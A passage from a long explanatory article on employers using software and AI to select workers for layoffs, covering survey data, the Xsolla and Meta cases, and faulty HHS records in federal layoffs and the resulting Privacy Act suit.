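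The OECD also asked managers who use the tools about problems they had seen. The most common answer, from 28 percent, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong, which is close to the problem philosophers have argued about. The next most common, at 27 percent each, were being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health.

SHRM, the HR association, surveyed its panel of HR professionals in December 2025. Its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and the panel is not a random sample of employers. One advantage over the résumé companies' polls is that the survey asked about 138 specific uses of AI. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said their HR function had adopted AI. The most common area was recruiting (27 percent), followed by HR technology (21 percent), learning and development (17 percent)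 and employee experience (14 percent). Labour relations and talent management were among the areas where AI was used least. SHRM gives no figure for using AI to choose whom to lay off.

Both sorts of survey asked about hiring, so their results can be compared there. MyPerfectResume found that 73 percent of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Three months earlier, SHRM's figure for recruiting was 27 percent. The wording may explain part of the difference, since an HR professional could use a chatbot on applications even if the organisation hasn't adopted an AI tool. Even so, a gap that large suggests the résumé companies' figures for layoffs are also too high.

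### Companies that admitted it, denied it or stayed silent

The clearest case is Xsolla, a video game payments company that dismissed about 150 people in August 2021, most of them in the Russian city of Perm. Its founder and chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, who made the decision, told them in a leaked email that his "big data team" had analysed their activity. The company confirmed that the email was real, according to Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021). The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reported that 147 of about 500 staff were dismissed, that Agapitov had called them "non-involved and unproductive" in the email, and that employees hadn't known about the system.

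WN Hub's *Xsolla founder on mass layoffs and AI-based employee appraisal system* summarises an interview in which Agapitov explained the method to the Russian news site Meduza. Since early 2021 Xsolla had rated each employee on a 100-point scale using 30 characteristics, such as writing and reading articles. He took the idea from organisations that regularly dismiss the least engaged tenth of their staff, and said he hadn't planned such a large cut until the company stopped growing by 40 percent a year. The cut therefore counts as a layoff, even though he described the people dismissed as unproductive.

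The press called the system AI, but a score built from 30 characteristics could equally be a fixed formula that a spreadsheet can calculate. Its weakness was the same as in Marta's case at the invented insurer. It measured activity in the company's software, and someone can do valuable work without reading many articles. Xsolla may have realized this itself. PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage* reported that after the emails went out, Agapitov suggested in another interview that 60 of the recipients might stay. If they did, the company reversed about 40 percent of its selections, and it reviewed them only after telling people they had lost their jobs. WN Hub's *Former Xsolla programmer sues CEO Aleksandr Agapitov* reported that one dismissed programmer sued for reinstatement, lost pay and a million roubles in damages.

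Contractors who worked on Facebook through the consulting firm Accenture alleged that in 2022 about 60 of them joined a hastily arranged video call, where Accenture representatives who didn't give their names said an algorithm had selected them "at random". The workers spoke to the news site Insider, and Engadget's *Dozens of Facebook contractors lost their jobs* repeated their account. Facebook declined to comment and Accenture denied that it had fired anyone, according to ForkLog. Accenture may have denied this because the workers could apply for other jobs at the firm. International Business Times quotes an Accenture spokesperson calling it "inaccurate to report that there is a layoff move in Austin", where the firm had an office. None of these responses addresses whether an algorithm chose the workers.

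If the contractors' account is right, the algorithm picked workers at random and, unlike Xsolla's, didn't assess them. A random draw can't count a bad review or a medical absence against a worker, but it also gives the worker no reason beyond bad luck. It is also possible that there was no random draw and that blaming an algorithm was the easiest thing to do on a difficult call. Employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, brought a separate lawsuit over its layoffs in 2026.

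After Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, hundreds of former employees gathered in an online chatroom to work out how the company had chosen them. One wondered about a "mindless algorithm carefully designed not to violate any laws", in a message that the Washington Post could not verify. Google told the paper that there was "no algorithm involved", and no public evidence contradicts this. But Google didn't say what it meant by an algorithm, which can be as simple as a manager sorting a spreadsheet by performance rating and cutting the employees at the bottom.

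Amazon's warehouses often come up in the same discussions, although workers there were dismissed individually, not laid off. The Verge reported in 2019 on a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year, and it said that supervisors could override the system. The case shows that a large employer let software start dismissals, but not how Amazon chooses whom to lay off when it cuts jobs to save money.

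### Why outsiders rarely find out

Employers have little reason to disclose that they use software to choose whom to lay off. In February 2023, during a wave of technology layoffs, Marketplace noted that no employer had disclosed using algorithms in the recent cuts. Westfall told the programme that disclosing the use of software may make the choice look less like one person's prejudice, but that laid-off staff will then ask how the algorithm works and what data it used. A company that "just plucked a product off the shelf" may have no answer. Other executives have probably noticed that Xsolla's candour brought it weeks of hostile coverage and a lawsuit.

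Employees can seldom find out whether software helped choose whom to lay off. *Algorithmic Management* (Holubova, 2025) reports a survey of 1,395 workers about software that manages or monitors staff. A third knew that their workplace used such tools, a third believed that it didn't, and the rest didn't know. Software used for layoffs is probably harder to notice, because workers may encounter management tools every day, while a layoff list exists for a few weeks and is seen by only a handful of people.

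Executives at some companies don't know whether their own managers use AI to choose whom to lay off. If a manager pastes six performance reviews into a chatbot on a personal account and asks who contributes least, the employer has no record of it, and the manager may pass the answer on as their own judgement. Vendors may not know either. Jeff Schwartz of Gloat, whose software recommends employees for open roles, told Verma that he didn't think clients were using it to make layoff lists, but clients wouldn't have to tell him if they were.

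Public information about these tools often comes from insiders. In 2018 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon had tested a recruiting tool that marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club champion". Public employers are easier to observe. US federal agencies, for example, must rank staff under published rules. For private companies, lawsuits may be the most promising source, since a court can order an employer to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish.

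### How common it probably is

The share of employers that use software to choose whom to lay off depends heavily on what counts as software. If a spreadsheet that adds up scores counts, most large layoffs probably involve software, and Capterra's figure of 98 percent is not far off.

Official use of AI to select people for layoffs is much rarer. In SHRM's December 2025 survey, no more than 14 percent of organisations used AI in any area of HR other than recruiting, HR technology, and learning and development, and choosing layoffs would be only one of many uses within its area. A reasonable guess is that fewer than one in ten US organisations had adopted an AI tool for this purpose at the end of 2025. The share was probably higher among the largest employers, because 60 percent of organisations with at least 5,000 staff used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer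 than 100. Another 7 percent of the HR professionals surveyed said their function would start using AI in 2026.

Informal use by managers is probably the most common form of AI advice on layoffs and the hardest to estimate. Resume Builder's 40 percent is best read as an upper limit. MyPerfectResume's figure for AI in hiring was 2.7 times SHRM's, and if Resume Builder overstated AI use in layoffs by the same factor, the true share of managers would be about 15 percent. That correction is crude because it borrows a ratio from a different question put to different people. In 2026, the OECD is repeating its surveys of workers and employers about AI. A better estimate would require asking a representative sample of managers who recently took part in a layoff whether the software supplied data, suggested names or drew up the list.

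## The 2026 lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

*Doe v. Meta Platforms* appears to be the first case against a major US company over the alleged use of AI to choose whom to lay off, according to CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*. Twenty-six anonymous employees filed it on July 13, 2026, in the federal court for northern California. Meta denies that AI chose anyone, and no court has decided who is right.

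Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. In an internal memo, it said the cuts would make it more efficient and offset its other investments, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). Meta notified the affected employees in May. The lawsuit concerns how it chose them, not its reasons for making the cuts.

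The plaintiffs include engineers, managers, researchers and designers in six states and Washington, D.C. In the two years before the layoff, each had taken or sought protected leave or requested a disability accommodation, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. Protected leave is time off that an employer may not legally hold against an employee, such as leave after a birth or during a serious illness. Eight plaintiffs are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy leave, and four are men who had taken parental leave. One woman says she learned of her layoff two days before giving birth.

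The plaintiffs had all taken leave or needed accommodations, but that isn't evidence of discrimination by itself, because they joined the case on that basis. Meta had about 80,000 employees. If one in ten had taken leave in those two years, a layoff that ignored leave would still have removed about 800 people who had taken it. To show that leave made a difference, the plaintiffs need to compare the share of leave-takers who lost their jobs with the share of other employees who did, and Meta has the records for that.

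### The systems named in the complaint

The 71-page complaint says that Meta didn't rely on the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". It alleges that the company used a "constellation" of internal AI systems to score, rank and select employees:

- Metamate, Meta's internal assistant, which runs on a large language model.
- "Second brain" agents, which employees trained on their own documents and messages.
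- Activity monitoring. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* lists keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages, emails and location among the data that Meta allegedly collected from company devices.
- Dashboards of AI token use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the count shows how much an employee uses AI tools. The dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to the passage of the complaint in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).
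- AI-assisted performance reviews, including software that helped to rank employees and to calibrate their ratings, which means adjusting them so that different managers apply the same standard.

A dashboard only supplies data, while an assistant like Metamate could have recommended people to lay off. The plaintiffs never saw the layoff list being made. They allege that these systems together produced it, but can't say which system contributed what.

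According to the complaint, many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave, and Meta did not pause or adjust them. One plaintiff says her AI-adoption score dropped because the system treated her leave as a gap in her use of AI tools. An engineer says his ratings fell after he took leave to recover from an injury.

According to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026), another plaintiff alleges that a manager warned him he would be selected for layoff if he took medical leave. If true, this is evidence that a person held leave against him, but it reveals little about software.

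### How a score can penalise leave

Suppose a company compares two engineers over 26 weeks by counting the units of work they complete. Anna completes 10 units a week but spends 13 weeks on parental leave. Ben completes 6 units a week and works throughout.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked | 13 | 26 |
| Units per week worked | 10 | 6 |
| Total units | 130 | 156 |

Ben ranks higher by total output, although Anna produces far more per week worked. The software can produce this unfair ranking from correct numbers and without any information about leave, since a manager who sees only 130 and 156 will conclude that Anna does less. At these rates, any leave longer than about ten and a half weeks puts her behind Ben.

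Dividing output by weeks worked fixes this case but not every case. It gives no weekly rate for an employee who was away for all 26 weeks. It also doesn't help Carla, who worked all 26 weeks but produced 5 units a week because of a disability. Her total is 130, like Anna's, and her weekly rate is still below Ben's. The complaint also covers employees in her position and alleges that the law required Meta to review them individually.

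The penalty can also persist after the original score is gone. Suppose Anna's manager looks at the totals in December and gives her a lower rating than Ben. In April, an executive who has never seen the totals decides to lay off whoever has the lower rating. Anna loses her job because of her leave, even though the executive used no AI and knew nothing about the leave.

### Meta's account

Meta's defence rests largely on sworn declarations by Linh Doan, a director in its HR department. Doan says business leaders made the selections using "documented, neutral criteria" that Meta had set before anyone considered individual names. The permitted criteria were job level, past performance, the most recent rating, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills, and "spans and layers", which covers how many people a manager supervises and how far an employee sits below the chief executive. Leaders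 had to apply one or more of these within their own decisional unit.

The declaration Meta filed on July 23 states that "AI did not select anyone for termination." It also responds to most of the complaint's specific allegations, according to CXM's account of the filing.

| Alleged source of the selections | Meta's sworn answer |
|---|---|
| Metamate | AI did not assist anyone in making selection decisions |
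| "Second brain" agents | Their training data was not a criterion |
| Activity monitoring | The tool launched on April 22, when selection was well under way, and neither HR nor business leaders could see its data |
| Dashboards of token use | Neither token use nor AI adoption was a criterion |
| AI-assisted reviews and ranking | AI did not calculate performance scores or rank employees |

The launch date is the easiest of these claims to check and could hurt the plaintiffs' case most. If Meta switched the monitoring tool on only four weeks before the May 20 layoffs, its data can't have influenced selections that leaders had already made. The broad denial about AI assistance is harder to confirm. An HR director can describe the official process, but probably can't know whether any leader privately asked Metamate for an opinion. Metamate's logs might show this, if Meta kept them.

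Doan also says that decision-makers could not see who had taken leave and that they judged everyone by the same criteria. That is a good answer to the charge that Meta deliberately targeted people on leave, but a weaker answer to the complaint about scores, because an executive who can't see that Anna was on leave can't correct a rating that her leave lowered.

### Whether AI influenced the ratings

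Performance ratings were among Meta's criteria, so AI could have affected the layoffs indirectly through the ratings. The plaintiffs allege that AI use had become a core measure of performance through an internal programme called Checkpoint. CXM points out that the July 23 declaration doesn't address whether an employee's use of AI tools counted towards their rating.

This gap is narrower than CXM suggests. In filings and statements the week before, Meta had already denied relying on AI usage to conduct performance reviews, according to a Reuters analysis by Wiessner (2026), *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is ...*. It remains possible that managers relied on raw totals such as code commits (the changes a programmer submits), which the plaintiffs also mention, or that they had an AI assistant summarise an employee's year and then chose the rating themselves.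 In the second case, it would still be true that AI didn't calculate the score.

No court has found that either possibility happened at Meta, and the company says people made its decisions. But if either did happen, Doan's statements about the selection could be accurate and software could still have influenced who was on the list.

The leave problem could arise without AI. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's commentary on the case, explains that US law forbids employers to count protected leave against an employee, and that a metric can have that effect without mentioning leave. A manager who counted Anna's output by hand would make the same mistake. The plaintiffs could therefore win on leave even if they are wrong about the AI.

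The plaintiffs had reasons to centre their complaint on AI. It invokes California's new rules on automated decisions, and the employment lawyer Brian Markovitz told Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*, that he thinks the suit is partly a strategy to attract attention and judicial oversight. However, this focus lets Meta answer much of the complaint by denying that it used AI.

That denial also makes it hard for Meta to blame a machine later because, unlike Xsolla, it says its executives made the choices. Its leaders are therefore the people to ask what the ratings measured and whether anyone checked whether leave had affected them.

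### Judge Orrick's order of July 17

As a condition of employment, the plaintiffs had signed arbitration agreements, which send disputes such as their discrimination claims to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. A narrow exception lets either side ask a court for temporary protection while an arbitration is pending. Employers normally use such exceptions to stop someone from taking trade secrets or clients, but the Meta employees used theirs to request a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order, to stop layoffs that would become final starting July 22.

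Judge William Orrick refused to issue the order. Courts weigh four things before granting one: how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without it, how the hardships on each side compare, and the public interest.

Judge Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing that they will probably win. Sellers (2026) explains in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the two sides had filed sharply conflicting sworn statements, and that nobody had yet tested Meta's. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the order "confirms that the core of this case is moving forward". That is a generous reading, since Orrick also said he had to take Meta at its word for now because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it.

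The decision depended mainly on irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another remedy can't repair later. The plaintiffs listed five such harms: losing health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares, immigration status, and any chance to undo the layoff once Meta had completed it. CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open* reports that their lawyer, Barbara Cowan, argued at the hearing that nobody gets a second chance to give birth or bond with a new baby. Meta's lawyer replied that the employees were losing only employer-subsidised health cover.

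Orrick found that an arbitrator could remedy four of the five harms with damages, back pay or similar relief. That is clearly right for shares and wages. It is less convincing for leave, since a payment next year doesn't give a parent back the first weeks with a child, but the order follows earlier rulings in treating such losses as compensable with money. Orrick also did not think the balance of hardships or the public interest favoured the plaintiffs.

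Four of the plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored. After losing their jobs, they would have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. "Loss of immigration is different," Orrick wrote, as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He thought this loss was probably irreparable harm and might justify an injunction, but he wanted more information first. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* describes the result as partial relief for the four. The order didn't protect their jobs, and only required Meta to explain by July 23 how and why it had selected them.

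### Meta's reasons for selecting the four visa holders

In its reply, Meta explains individual selections in unusual detail, though this is only the company's side. Meta says it chose Doe 15, an engineer, because of a "Met Most Expectations" rating, which it regards as below expectations. It says the rating came before his health condition and his request for leave. If those dates are right, his leave can't have lowered the rating, and the argument about scores doesn't help him. Meta says Doe 9, a designer, lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need, which doesn't depend on a productivity score either.

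The other two are closer to Anna's case. Doe 4, a scientist on parental leave, had a 2025 rating of "Consistently Met Expectations", which Meta calls "the lowest rating that does not fall below expectations". Meta says he performed worse than the colleagues it kept. Doe 26, also a scientist, received her notice less than two weeks after returning from parental leave. Meta selected her by the same two criteria, job level and past performance. Whether leave affected either selection depends on how their managers arrived at the ratings.

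Meta compares the plaintiffs with their colleagues, but the comparisons prove less than they seem to. For example, Meta says it kept 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it, but that number alone doesn't show what share of them it cut. If the group had 14 such people, Meta cut one, or 7 percent. If it had 20, Meta cut seven, or 35 percent. Either rate would still need to be compared with the rate for colleagues who hadn't taken leave.

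Meta says it cut nearly 40 percent of Doe 26's team and that nobody else it selected in her group had any history of leave. This makes it less likely that Meta was singling out people who took leave. But if Doe 26 was the only person in the group who had taken leave, Meta cut everyone in it who had.

### The August hearing and the arbitrations

The plaintiffs next sought a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have put them back in their jobs until the arbitrations ended. Orrick had said in July that he might change his mind if the plaintiffs found evidence of "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". Meta opposed the request on August 10. According to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026), Meta argued that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations" and that the plaintiffs could get everything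 they wanted in arbitration.

At the hearing on August 24, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). Orrick thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could also pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. He did not formally rule on the injunction. Time mattered most to the visa holders, because 33 of the 60 days had already passed for anyone whose job ended on July 22.

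The plaintiffs had begun individual arbitrations with the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers such cases, before Orrick's first ruling. Arbitrators, not the court, will decide whether Meta discriminated against them. Besides the audit, the plaintiffs want their jobs back and their lost pay, shares and benefits. Arbitration is confidential, so the public may never learn who won or what the evidence showed.

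### Why it is hard to prove what a tool did

Orrick wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". An employee may know their own rating and perhaps their dashboard score, but they don't know who drew up the list, what those people looked at or how a colleague scored. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former Meta employees to share what they know.

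Employees who sue usually get evidence from their employer through discovery, the stage of a case when each side must give the other documents and answer questions. Orrick wrote that discovery in the arbitrations would be "necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". The employees needed evidence to stop the layoffs, but they could expect to get most of it only in the arbitrations, after the layoffs had taken effect.

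Arbitration agreements make it harder to prove that a score penalises leave. Most American workers have one, according to Wiessner, and it generally prevents them from joining a class action. Anna can prove her claim only by showing how the score treated many people who took leave and many who didn't, but an arbitrator may decide that one person's case doesn't justify disclosing so many personnel records. Each of the 26 may have to win access to those records separately.

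Because arbitration is confidential, an employee who proves that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees", Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, told Wiessner. The 26 plaintiffs have an advantage over the thousands of others who lost their jobs at Meta, because they share lawyers who will at least learn what to ask for. Markovitz expects the cases to end in confidential outcomes that set little precedent, and he believes arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly.

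Companies reply that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court. An arbitrator can also examine Meta's evidence far more closely than Orrick could in the few days he had before the July order. Employees bound by the agreements can still try to prove what a tool did, but each has to do it alone, and others learn little from the result. Lawsuits against companies that sell hiring software have reached open court more easily. Workday, for example, has no arbitration agreements with the people who apply for jobs at its customers.

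Even with full access to the records, it can be hard to show that a particular person lost their job because of a score. Someone would have to adjust the score for leave, work out what rating the employee would then have received, and apply the layoff criteria again. In the example of Anna and Ben this is easy, because correcting the totals swaps their places. At Meta, leaders could combine ratings with skills, location and job level, so some people with unfairly low ratings would have lost their jobs anyway. An independent audit could repeat the calculation for everyone in a group, as long as Meta had kept the original data and could explain how its managers had used it.

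## Layoff software and faulty records in the US federal government

When a US federal agency lays people off, it usually has to rank them by a published formula. Employees who receive a notice can inspect the ranking, a right that the employees suing Meta don't have. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) laid off about 10,000 people, many of whom immediately noticed mistakes in their notices. Their lawsuit concerns the records that HHS kept about them, not the formula.

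### How the retention register works

The federal layoff rules are in part 351 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency first defines a competitive area, the part of the organisation within which employees compete to stay, much like a selection pool in Britain. Within that area, it groups interchangeable jobs into competitive levels. It then ranks the employees in each affected level on a retention register and lays people off from the bottom.

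Until September 2026, the rules ranked employees in this order:

1. **Tenure**, meaning the type of appointment. Career employees came first, then those still working towards career status, then people on term and similar appointments.
2. **Veterans' preference.** Within each tenure group, veterans with a serious service-connected disability came first, then others with veterans' preference, then everyone else.
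3. **Length of service, plus extra years for performance.** Each of an employee's last three ratings was worth 20 years at Level 5 ("outstanding"), 16 at Level 4 and 12 at Level 3. The agency averaged the three, rounded any fraction up, and moved the employee's start date back by that many years.

Suppose an agency must lay off either Dana or Luis. Both are career employees and neither is a veteran. Dana earned three top ratings, but somebody entered one of them as a 3.

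| | Dana, correct record | Dana, wrong record | Luis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | June 2012 | June 2012 | March 2010 |
| Last three ratings | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Extra years | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Adjusted start date | June 1992 | June 1994 | March 1994 |

The error in Dana's record moves her from 21 months ahead of Luis to three months behind him, so she loses a job she would have kept with the correct record. The agency applied the formula correctly, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

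Dana, however, can find the mistake easily, because a layoff notice lists the ratings the agency used and she knows what hers were. She can also work out that she lost her job because of the mistake, which Marta couldn't do with the insurer's neural network. The old rules also limited the damage, because a wrong rating could never rank Dana below someone in a lower tenure group.

### AutoRIF and the Workforce Reshaping Tool

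The Defense Department developed a program called AutoRIF decades ago to help with these rankings. Kunkler (2025) describes it as a tool to assist the people who decide whom to lay off, in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the privacy organisation EPIC. Few agencies seem to have relied on it. In 2025, HR staff still did most federal layoffs by hand, using spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance, according to Reuters sources cited by The Independent (2025).

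In February 2025, Wired reported that engineers from DOGE, the cost-cutting office, were modifying AutoRIF. Reuters reported in May that they had finished and that the program had been renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs* (2025) carries the Reuters story, which attributes the new name to three unnamed sources. One of them expected the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, to begin demonstrations and add users within weeks. DOGE, OPM, the White House and the Pentagon didn't respond to Reuters.

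No public report establishes that the revised program contains AI, or which agencies have used it to lay people off. Kunkler discusses it as part of "an era of AI-driven employment decisions" but also writes that it was unclear how DOGE had changed it. Producing a retention register doesn't require AI, since a program only has to follow fixed rules to add up credits and sort a list.

Even a simple program could change how agencies carry out layoffs. Nick Bednar, a law professor, told reporters that if the tool works, agencies could use it "to remove a massive number of federal employees from their positions". An HR specialist who spends days on a spreadsheet may notice a blank field or an odd rating. A program that ranks thousands of people in minutes will miss these unless its designers built in a check, though an automated check could be more thorough than a tired specialist's review. The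 public reports don't describe such a check.

HHS sent its layoff notices the month before Reuters reported that the tool was ready, so the finished tool can't have caused the problems there.

### The health department's layoff notices

HHS announced on March 27, 2025 that it would lay off about 10,000 of its more than 80,000 employees, merge 28 divisions into 15 and cut its regional offices from ten to five. It delayed the layoff notices over a weekend so that, in a spokesperson's words, "all the data could be triple checked". It began emailing them in the early hours of Tuesday, April 1. Some employees learned they had lost their jobs when their security badges stopped working.

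Seven of them sued two months later. Jackson, Adams, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Class Action Complaint*, describe several sorts of error in the notices:

- **Performance ratings.** All seven say that HHS listed lower ratings than they had received. Catherine Jackson, who was 68 and worked on childcare programmes, saw a recent rating of 3 and says she had never received less than a 4. She was a few months short of qualifying for a pension.
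- **Competitive areas.** Melissa Adams worked for a grants office in Washington, D.C., from her home in Massachusetts, as a disability accommodation. Her notice stated that everyone in her competitive area would go, but her supervisor and the person who reported to her both stayed. She suspects that HHS had recorded her as part of its Boston office, which it was dismantling.
- **Competitive levels.** Some notices left this field blank, and others had codes that HHS had apparently never used before.

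The notices also told some employees to direct questions to a person who had died the year before.

The plaintiffs trace the errors to databases that didn't exchange information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agency where Jackson worked each kept performance ratings in a different system. None of the systems could send ratings to the department's main HR database, so staff had to retrieve them by hand. In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton warned the FDA that its systems could produce conflicting data about the same employees.

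The government had also planned a check of the records, but the deadline fell two weeks after the HHS layoff notices went out. In February 2025, OPM and the White House budget office told agencies to confirm by April 14 that they had reviewed every employee's job description, four latest performance ratings, service date and veteran status.

Some of the data was much less formal than a rating. On March 21, according to the complaint, a DOGE liaison asked the FDA's technology office which systems were "mission critical" and who supported them, and wanted an update that afternoon. The office's head, Vid Desai, was on leave, so his security chief answered without consulting him. The people on the resulting list, including the security chief, apparently kept their jobs. Desai lost his job and is one of the plaintiffs. If the plaintiffs are right that the list influenced the cuts, one official's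 hurried opinion did more than any formula to determine who was laid off, and it didn't appear on anyone's layoff notice.

The plaintiffs make a similar allegation about the weekly work emails that DOGE reportedly planned to feed into a language model. They believe the government compiled the replies to judge whose work was essential, but they have not proved it.

### Who blamed whom

HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon said that "to the extent there are errors", they came from inaccurate data kept by the department's "multiple, siloed HR divisions". He added that the reorganisation would fix the divisions' systems. Shortly before the layoffs, DOGE official Brad Smith had complained that one HHS agency had 700 computer systems that couldn't communicate with each other. The plaintiffs agree that the systems were faulty but blame the leadership for using them. They say the FDA's technology staff had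 tried for years to repair the systems without enough support from leadership.

Bad data is a poor excuse for HHS, which had already postponed the layoff notices because of doubts about its data. On April 3, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that he and DOGE had always expected to make mistakes, and that "20% of those are going to have to be reinstated", which would be 2,000 of the 10,000 people laid off. The following week he said that reviewing the cuts beforehand "takes too long and you lose political momentum". State of New York's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a separate lawsuit by a group of states over the same layoffs, cites these remarks as evidence that the selection was arbitrary.

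HHS replies that Kennedy meant mistakes about which divisions to close, not mistakes in personnel files, and that it has since corrected some errors by withdrawing notices, according to Government Executive (2026). That reading is plausible, but a plan to cut first and reinstate later, much like Xsolla's, still leaves employees to find the errors after they have lost access to their offices and email.

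Kennedy accepted responsibility for the cuts as a whole. He told Congress that Elon Musk, who led DOGE, had helped to identify waste, "but it was up to me to make the decision." His statement establishes who approved the layoffs but not who should have checked Jackson's rating, and nobody at HHS has publicly said that job was theirs.

### *Jackson v. Kennedy*

The seven employees don't ask the court to decide whether HHS should have made the cuts or followed the layoff rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Fired federal workers say HHS, DOGE violated federal privacy law*. Instead they rely on the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires federal agencies to keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly. The opinion in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Jackson v. Kennedy* lists four things that an employee must prove:

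1. The agency made a decision that harmed the employee.
2. It failed to keep the employee's records accurate enough for a fair decision.
3. The inaccurate record caused the decision, so that with a correct record the employee would have kept the job.
4. The agency acted intentionally or willfully. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, and the violation must be so serious that anyone should have known it was unlawful.

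An employee who proves all four receives compensation for actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000.

The plaintiffs' second claim rests on a 1988 amendment about computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find, for example, people wrongly collecting benefits. Its sponsor complained that people had lost benefits because of "unverified information produced by a computer match". The amendment requires an agency to verify a match independently and let the person contest it before acting against them. The plaintiffs argue that HHS, DOGE, OPM and the budget office matched personnel records and skipped these steps. If the court agrees that this was a matching programme, the employees will benefit from a duty of human review that predates concerns about language models.

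The government asked Judge Beryl Howell to dismiss the case, arguing that a separate law sends disputes over federal jobs to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' appeals. On January 22, 2026, Howell rejected this argument, partly because the Board can't hear Privacy Act claims and the employees would have had nowhere else to bring them. She let both claims proceed against HHS, three of its agencies, OPM, the budget office and DOGE. She dismissed the claims against Kennedy, Musk and other officials only because they duplicated the claims against the agencies, so the dismissal doesn't clear the officials.

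The ruling also does not establish that HHS did anything wrong, because at that stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. Howell noted that Privacy Act claims often fail later for lack of evidence. But she was unimpressed by the argument that the delayed notices showed care, since HHS had allowed "one, single, two-day weekend" to review the records behind 10,000 dismissals.

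HHS's best defence on the third requirement is its claim that ratings, service dates and veterans' preference "were not a factor" in who lost their jobs, because it cut whole offices. If HHS closed Jackson's whole office, it had nobody to rank her against, and she would have lost her job even with a perfect rating. She would then have to prove that wrong ratings made the entire office look worse to the people choosing which offices to close, which is much harder.

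The same defence is weak against Adams. When an agency closes whole offices, the most important fact about an employee is which office they belong to, and she says HHS got hers wrong. The fact that her supervisor kept their job is also better evidence than anything the Meta plaintiffs have been able to offer about how Meta chose them.

Even a win would leave a large gap in what the Privacy Act covers, because courts have held that employees can use it to challenge errors of fact but not an official's judgement. Jackson could challenge a database that shows a 3 when her manager gave her a 4, but not a 3 that her manager gave her unfairly. The Act probably wouldn't help a federal employee whom software had scored unfairly either, as long as the agency had copied the score correctly. It also doesn't apply to private employers such as Meta.

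The case has moved slowly since the ruling. In March 2026, two of the plaintiffs dropped out and the remaining five dropped their claims against the CDC, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Jackson v. Kennedy*. In July, Howell ordered the government to hand over three documents about its layoff and reorganisation plans without blacking out material it considered irrelevant. The government had until November 30 to produce documents from seven officials' files. The plaintiffs have until March 12, 2027 to ask to represent everyone whose notice didn't match their official records. They therefore have a chance to show a pattern across thousands of notices, unlike the Meta employees, who are each in a separate arbitration.

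In October 2026, another federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully given DOGE access to sensitive data about federal employees, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). That case also involves the Privacy Act, but it concerns access to the records, not their accuracy.

### How the 2026 rules raise the cost of a wrong rating

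The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since changed the formula. It published the final version on August 3, 2026, and the new rules took effect on September 2 (OPM, *Reduction in Force*, 2026). Agencies must still apply the old rules to earlier notices, so the change doesn't affect the HHS case.

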